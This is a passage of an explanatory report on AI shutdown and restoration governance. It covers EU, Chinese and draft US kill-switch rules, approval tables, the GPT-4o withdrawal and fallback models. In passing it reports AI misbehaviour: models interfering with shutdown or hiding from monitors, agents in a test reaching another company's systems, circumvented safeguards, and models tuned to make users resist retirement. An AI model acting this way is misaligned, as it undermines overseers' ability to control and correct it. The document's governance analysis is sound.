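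| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| China's rules on generative AI and network incidents | 1 to 4 hours for serious network incidents | Provider must promptly stop illegal content; authorities can suspend the service |
| Draft US AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Federal order after an incident |

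Most of these deadlines are too long to help during the emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs less than six hours after the decisive alert, well before the shortest American deadline would have passed. Reports are more useful afterwards, when an authority can warn other companies to look for the same fault.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to include a "stop" button or something similar that lets the people overseeing a system interrupt it. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

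Under Article 26, a business customer that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must also suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It doesn't have to wait for either to agree. National authorities can also order a correction or withdrawal under Article 79, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

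Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, could slow a repair. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider investigating an incident must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The rule is meant to preserve evidence. A provider can comply and still act fast by saving a complete copy of the faulty version before rolling back, and by telling the authorities at once instead of using the full 15 days.

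The most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns this into numbers, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
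- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The power to stop these models is newer. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has let the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making the request, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and accept binding commitments instead. The dialogue gives the company a better hearing than Anthropic had in June 2026, but the procedure suits a dispute that can last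 for months and would be a poor way to stop a model that is already doing damage.

### China's emergency rules

Article 14 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service to break the law, the provider must act against that user, for instance by restricting functions or ending access. The authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

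The reporting deadlines are also much shorter. Under rules on network security incidents that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious enough incident within one hour, and most other operators within four. These rules cover incidents such as breaches and outages of AI services, not every harmful answer from a model. Within an hour, a company can report little more than that something is wrong, but that may be enough for an authority to warn others.

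China also included AI safety in its February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan, which covers disasters and epidemics. This gives officials an existing chain of command if an AI incident spreads across several provinces or industries. In the US, by contrast, officials had to find a legal basis for stopping Fable 5 as they went along.

The Chinese approach would probably stop a dangerous public model faster than the European one. But the value of that speed depends on what counts as illegal content, which in China includes political speech that the government dislikes. A provider must therefore use the same procedure against criticism as against instructions for a weapon.

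### The draft US shutdown bill

A bill in Congress would give the US government a power to stop models that does not depend on export law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to be able to do four things:

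- stop the model from running;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would have to consider requiring milder measures too, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to weigh the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

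After an incident, the homeland security secretary could order any of the four actions, in proportion to the danger. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could block the order. The company would then have to preserve the weights and records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would also check compliance itself, which could catch a forgotten copy like the one OpenAI found in July. The maximum penalty for defying an order would be $20 million a day, which is about what the smallest company covered would earn from the system in two weeks.

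A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to court within 60 days. If the secretary did not answer the request within five days, it would fail and the restriction would continue. That is sensible for a few days, but the bill sets no expiry date for orders and includes no procedure for restoring the model, so a mistaken order could last as long as the government did nothing.

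The power is also narrower than its supporters suggest. Under the bill's text, the secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred" before ordering a stop, and could not order one merely because testers had found something alarming. Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, hiding from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. In the announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), one supporter praises the power for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe.

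Lieu's office says that the bill addresses the problems behind OpenAI's July incident and the suspension of Fable 5, but it is doubtful that the bill would cover either. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July attack began inside such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could reply that this no longer counted as a test once the agents reached another company's systems. Researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody has shown that the model caused harm on that scale or escaped anyone's control.

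In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. The original text of a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties on incident reporting and other subjects. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but has not published a new text.

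The bill could also revive the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because it does not exempt copies of a model inside government systems. Read literally, it would require Anthropic to build the switch that the Pentagon had said it feared, one that could shut down the copies of Claude that Anthropic currently cannot reach. The Department of Homeland Security could avoid this when it writes the rules, for example by letting the government user control the switch for its own copies.

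## Approval rules for tightening, loosening and restoring a model

The draft AI Kill Switch Act would let one official order a model stopped but sets no terms for returning it to service. Most rules on AI also omit such terms. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, policies and other governance documents from the US, Europe and Asia. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping an AI system, and none specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

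One option is to let one person or a small group restrict a model for a short time, but require more people to approve loosening its restrictions or restoring it. A mistaken stop usually interrupts service for some hours, while a mistaken loosening can cause irreversible harm. When missing an emergency is much worse than stopping a model unnecessarily, the best quorum for stopping it is low. Laws on medicines and nuclear plants already work roughly this way.

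### Recent proposals

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every organisation that builds or uses advanced AI name a person who can stop a system, rather than only recommend stopping it. Under this proposal, one "no" would be enough, as it is before a rocket launch, when controllers ask each station in turn. The person who objects would have the same protection as a Toyota worker who pulls the "andon cord", which halts the production line. O'Brien and colleagues note that Amazon copied the andon cord when it let customer service agents withdraw a product after reports of defects.

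Perez focuses on government orders. An agency could order cloud companies and other infrastructure firms to interrupt a dangerous AI agent. The agency would have to state its reasons, the conditions for resuming and who may certify that those conditions are met. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary.

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early draft offered for criticism, proposes a schedule for responding to an incident. In the first six hours, the developer saves the evidence and pauses access where it can. An independent evaluator then checks the developer's account, and on the second day public officials decide whether to halt access or warn other companies. Officials might not decide for two days under this schedule, so the developer also needs a rule for keeping its own pause in place.

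### The approval table

The table below combines these ideas for a company with heads of safety, security and product, each with a deputy. The periods are illustrative.

| Change | Who may start it | Who must ratify it | By when | When it expires | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow emergency restriction, such as switching off one tool | Any responder on duty | One person from another team | Within 24 hours | After 3 days | It lapses if tests no longer show the fault |
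| Emergency shutdown, or a rollback that keeps every current safeguard | Any responder on duty | Two of the three heads | Within 24 hours | After 3 days | The model stays off, a fallback runs, and the decision passes to the chief executive |
| New emergency wording in the system prompt | Two responders from different teams | Two of the three heads | Within 24 hours | After 2 days | Engineers return to the last approved version |
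| Government emergency order | One agency named in law | A court or independent panel | Within a week | After 14 days, unless the agency shows a fresh need | The order lapses, and the company decides whether to restore the model |
| Return after a false alarm | Anyone affected may ask | Two heads who did not order the stop | Within 24 hours of the request | Never | The decision passes to the chief executive |
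| Return after a real fault | The team that repaired it | Two heads and an independent reviewer | Before the return | Never, but the release is gradual | The model stays off, and the chief executive explains why each week |
| Loosening | Any team | All three heads | Before the change | Never | Nothing changes |
| Mixed or disputed change | Any team | All three heads | Before the change | Never | Nothing changes, but a responder may still stop the model |
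| Permanent restriction or retirement | Any team | All three heads, after hearing from users | Before any emergency restriction expires | Review after 6 months | The emergency restriction's own default applies |

The entries on loosening are closest to existing practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the Emirati company G42 75% each for their rules on whether a model may go ahead. Anthropic and G42 scored only 50% on procedures for escalating a problem. Only Microsoft explicitly makes particular senior executives responsible for managing risks.

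Letting one responder stop a model also has a precedent. OpenAI's on-call staff can end a research run, and must pause it if they can't dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. IT departments normally allow some actions to be approved after they are taken. Independent review before a model is restored is rarer, though the US government tested Anthropic's repair before Fable 5 came back. The expiry dates, restoration deadlines and defaults for when nobody decides are proposals, and no large developer has published such rules for its public models.

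### Telling tightening from loosening

These rules work only if staff can quickly tell which row a change belongs in. Let A be everything the current settings allow, and B everything the proposed settings would allow. The change is a pure tightening if everything in B is already in A, and a pure loosening if B contains all of A and something more. If each set contains something the other lacks, the change is mixed.

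Software can apply this test to simple settings. Switching off a tool, removing users from a list, or lowering the score at which an existing filter blocks can only shrink what the model allows. A complete shutdown allows nothing, so it always passes. The test is much harder to apply to a new system prompt or different weights, because nobody can list everything a model might say.

A rollback often mixes tightening and loosening, because the older version may lack a newer safeguard. Engineers can list the safeguards that each version works with and have the rollback tool block any combination that drops one. They can also test the older version on a sample of dangerous requests that the current version refuses. If it answers none of 3,000, the share of such requests it would answer is probably below 0.1%. This test could take minutes, but it provides little evidence about kinds of request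 that the sample leaves out.

A stricter filter passes the formal test but can make people less safe if it blocks defenders, as happened to Hugging Face's investigators in July 2026. A company could keep a list of verified defenders who retain access during an emergency restriction, with extra monitoring in case somebody has stolen their accounts. If it can't do this safely, it should at least tell them at once that their access is restricted, so they can switch to a model of their own.

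Changes to a model's values are the easiest to disguise. An executive could make a chatbot favour one political party and call the edit a patch against misinformation. In May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt without any review to dictate its answer on a political topic. Banning new wording from the emergency route would prevent such edits, but it would also have delayed OpenAI's late-night prompt patch against GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

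The table therefore allows new wording only if two responders from different teams agree, and only for two days. The wording should tell the model to stop doing something specific, not tell it what to think about a disputed subject. Before releasing it, the responders could ask the model a fixed set of unrelated moral and political questions with and without the new text. If the answers shift noticeably, the edit should go through ordinary approval. When responders can't agree on how to classify a change, they should stop the model or switch off the affected function until they do.

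### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT showed how much distress a withdrawal can cause even when a newer model is available immediately. The company removed GPT-4o without notice when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (Willison, 2025). Accounts lost the older models when they received GPT-5, and their existing GPT-4o conversations opened in the new model.

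Some users had relied on GPT-4o for emotional support. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, a Japanese user describes crying all morning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some people had given their chatbot a name and personality, and believed that this companion could not exist without GPT-4o. Others had practical complaints, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* mentions disrupted routines and cancelled subscriptions.

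Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. By 12 August it was again available to all of them by default, according to VentureBeat, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Users without a paid subscription did not get it back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

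OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days' notice may not be "plenty" for someone who uses a model to cope with depression. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

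This evidence comes largely from people who chose to post, so it can't show how many users were harmed or how badly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) noted that no published study had yet measured the claims behind the protests. But the posts are enough to reject the assumption that withdrawing a model is harmless once users have a replacement. OpenAI had no emergency in August 2025 and could have given notice, as it did when it retired the model six months later.

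In a real emergency, a company can't give two weeks' notice. It can still tell users that they are talking to a different model, preserve their conversations and direct people in distress to human help. Users should have a hearing before a permanent withdrawal, but not a veto, because a veto might make the most emotionally manipulative model the hardest to switch off. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

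### Fallback models

A fallback is a substitute that takes over when a model stops. It reduces the harm from a false stop, so responders have less reason to hesitate. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the draft shutdown law would make the government a second party that could cut off a model businesses depend on, which gives them another reason to want a fallback.

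The company has to test the fallback with the current safeguards and check that it doesn't have the same fault. If there is a 30% chance that an older model shares the fault, switching to it removes only about 70% of the expected harm. Conventional software or human staff may then be safer for the most sensitive work, even if they are slower.

The company also needs enough computing power to run the fallback. Suppose hospitals, emergency services and utilities send 5% of all requests. A fallback that can handle 10% of normal traffic could serve them while everyone else waits. If all customers switched to it at once, it would fail for the hospitals too, so the company has to decide beforehand who gets priority.

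Perez would put part of this duty on customers. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, enough, for example, to triage patients or authorise payments. This is sensible because a developer can't know how every hospital uses its model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that for some work, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, even a good fallback may be riskier than limiting the use of AI in the first place.

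### Ending a restriction

If a stop is easy to impose and hard to lift, a false alarm can become a lasting restriction. Fable 5's 19-day suspension makes this a realistic worry. The people who decide whether to restore a model also have a personal reason to delay. If a restored model causes a disaster, everyone will know who approved its return, whereas the harm from keeping a safe model off is spread over many users.

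When a restriction has an expiry date, somebody has to justify it again to extend it, but its expiry should not automatically put a dangerous model back into service. Under the rules in the table, the responder's authority over a shutdown expires after three days and the decision moves to someone more senior. When a government order expires, the decision likewise returns to the company, which may keep the model off.

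Some researchers would reverse the default. Perez describes proposals for computer chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission. This would stop forgotten systems. But a missed renewal could also stop a hospital's safe model, and an official could shut down a company by doing nothing, without giving reasons that a court could examine.

To decide whether to restore a model, reviewers can estimate the chance that the fault is real and update it as they test. Suppose they start at 50% and have several independent tests, each of which catches a real fault 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. One clean test lowers the chance to 17%, a second to 3.8% and a third to 0.8%. If running a faulty model for a day does 100 times as much harm as going a day without a sound one, they should restore the model once the chance falls below about 1%, which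 takes three clean tests. If the ratio is ten, the limit is about 9% and two clean tests are enough. Repeating one test three times would not count as three tests, because it would probably miss the same fault each time.

Medical trials also separate the decision to pause from the decision to restart. O'Brien and colleagues describe how a company or an independent safety board could pause a COVID-19 vaccine trial after a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and could recommend restarting, staying stopped, or restarting slowly with more tests, and regulators reviewed its advice. Needing approval from several regulators can delay a restart. AstraZeneca, for example, had to get the consent of regulators in five countries, among them India and the UK, before it could go on with one of its trials. AI companies could face similar delays if every country insisted on approving a model's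 return, so governments would do better to agree on one reviewer whose tests they all accept.

Expiry dates can also become a formality if a tired manager renews every restriction. A renewal should therefore require new evidence or a test that still shows the fault. The company should publish how long its models stay restricted and how often reviewers find no fault. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging people on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than on outcomes. Reviewers judged on outcomes may avoid the hardest cases, as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rate low.

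### Rivals, officials and insiders

If a model is easy to stop, people could also stop it for their own purposes. A rival might exaggerate a jailbreak, an official might punish a company for its politics, and an employee might switch off a colleague's product out of spite.

Perez's history of escalators offers evidence for both sides of this argument. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. In Boston, a man became trapped on an escalator in February 2026, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. Boston's transit authority then reminded passengers to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

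The evidence on AI also suggests that people stop systems too rarely. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. However, a database of harmful incidents would leave out most needless stops, because they keep a system from running without causing a reportable accident. The figure shows that missed emergencies are common, but not that misuse of stops would stay rare if stopping became easier.

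The safeguards should differ for each group. Rivals and customers should be able to report a danger and have it tested quickly, but not stop the model themselves. Officials should have to give reasons, face prompt review and use the narrowest order that deals with the danger. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to AI incidents, includes a regional case in which OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority.

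Employees need protection for honest mistakes, or they will hesitate to stop a model. But someone who invents evidence, or who repeats a stop after reviewers have rejected it, without offering anything new, should lose the power to stop models and face discipline. London's railway rules similarly impose fines on people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

### Attackers and the fast route

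An attacker will look for the route with the fewest checks. If 40 employees can each stop a model alone, and each has a 1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year, an attacker has a 33% chance of gaining the power to stop the model that year. With five employees, the chance is about 5%. A company should therefore give employees this power only while they are on duty.

The stop command also needs protection. Perez describes a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. The system that carries out a stop should verify who is asking and not leave that decision to the model. A stop should also preserve files and records, so that an impostor can't use it to destroy evidence.

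If the fast route can only tighten a model, an attacker who gains control of it can cause an outage but can't obtain a more dangerous model. An outage can still be serious, particularly if it diverts a hospital to a weaker fallback that the attacker already knows how to exploit. The key that stops a model should therefore not also let its holder choose the replacement. Responders should only be able to switch to fallbacks that the company has approved, and the system should alert several people whenever they do.

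### The case for one uniform rule

A single approval process for every change has advantages. Staff practise it every day, nobody has to classify a change while tired, and a dishonest employee gains nothing by calling a loosening a safety patch. If any two of a dozen colleagues can approve a change within minutes, one process may be better than nine. A small company with a low-risk model could reasonably choose this.

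The argument is weaker when the ordinary process takes hours. A process strict enough for removing safeguards would delay a shutdown, and speeding it up would let staff remove safeguards just as quickly. A company can keep most of the simplicity by giving responders one separate tool that can only stop the model or switch off its functions, and sending every other change through normal approval. The table's additional rows are useful mainly at companies that often need to roll back or patch a model urgently.

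### A suspected fault at 3 a.m.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an AI agent that reads and answers email for thousands of businesses. At 03:00 on a Sunday, a monitor reports that the agent is sending customers' private documents to an unfamiliar address at 40 a minute. The cause could be an attack or a new backup service that many customers have just started using.

The company's uniform rule requires three of five approvers to agree to every change. Under the direction-based rule, the responder can stop the agent from sending email while still letting it read and draft messages.

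| Time | Uniform rule | Direction-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| 03:12 | The responder asks for permission to switch off sending | The responder switches off sending, and customers get a notice that messages are waiting |
| 05:00 | One approver has agreed | An engineer proposes a patch that would also remove a confirmation step, so it has to wait for full approval |
| 07:12 | The third approver agrees, and sending stops | Someone from another team ratifies the restriction |
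| 14:00 | A safe repair is ready | A safe repair is ready |
| 16:00 | Three approvers agree, and sending resumes | An independent reviewer is still testing the repair |
| 18:00 | Sending is working normally | Two heads and the reviewer approve, and sending begins to resume |

The direction-based rule stops the leak four hours earlier, which protects 9,600 documents. It also keeps the agent from sending email for six hours longer, because sending stops four hours sooner and resumes two hours later. If the agent sends 5,000 legitimate emails an hour, the extra six hours delay 30,000 of them.

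Suppose the address belongs to the backup service. Under the uniform rule, the approvers find this out before they reach three votes, and sending continues. Under the direction-based rule, sending is off from 03:12 until two heads restore it at 09:12, which again delays 30,000 emails and benefits no one.

If one alert in ten is real, the direction-based rule prevents the exposure of 960 documents per alert on average and delays 30,000 emails. It is the better rule if exposing one private document does more harm than delaying about 31 emails by a few hours. That is almost certainly true of medical records or passwords but not of restaurant menus, for which the company should want more evidence before letting one person switch off sending. If the delayed emails include a clinic's urgent test results, clinic staff would need to send them by hand, so the responder's notice has to reach the clinic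 at 03:12 rather than when the office opens.
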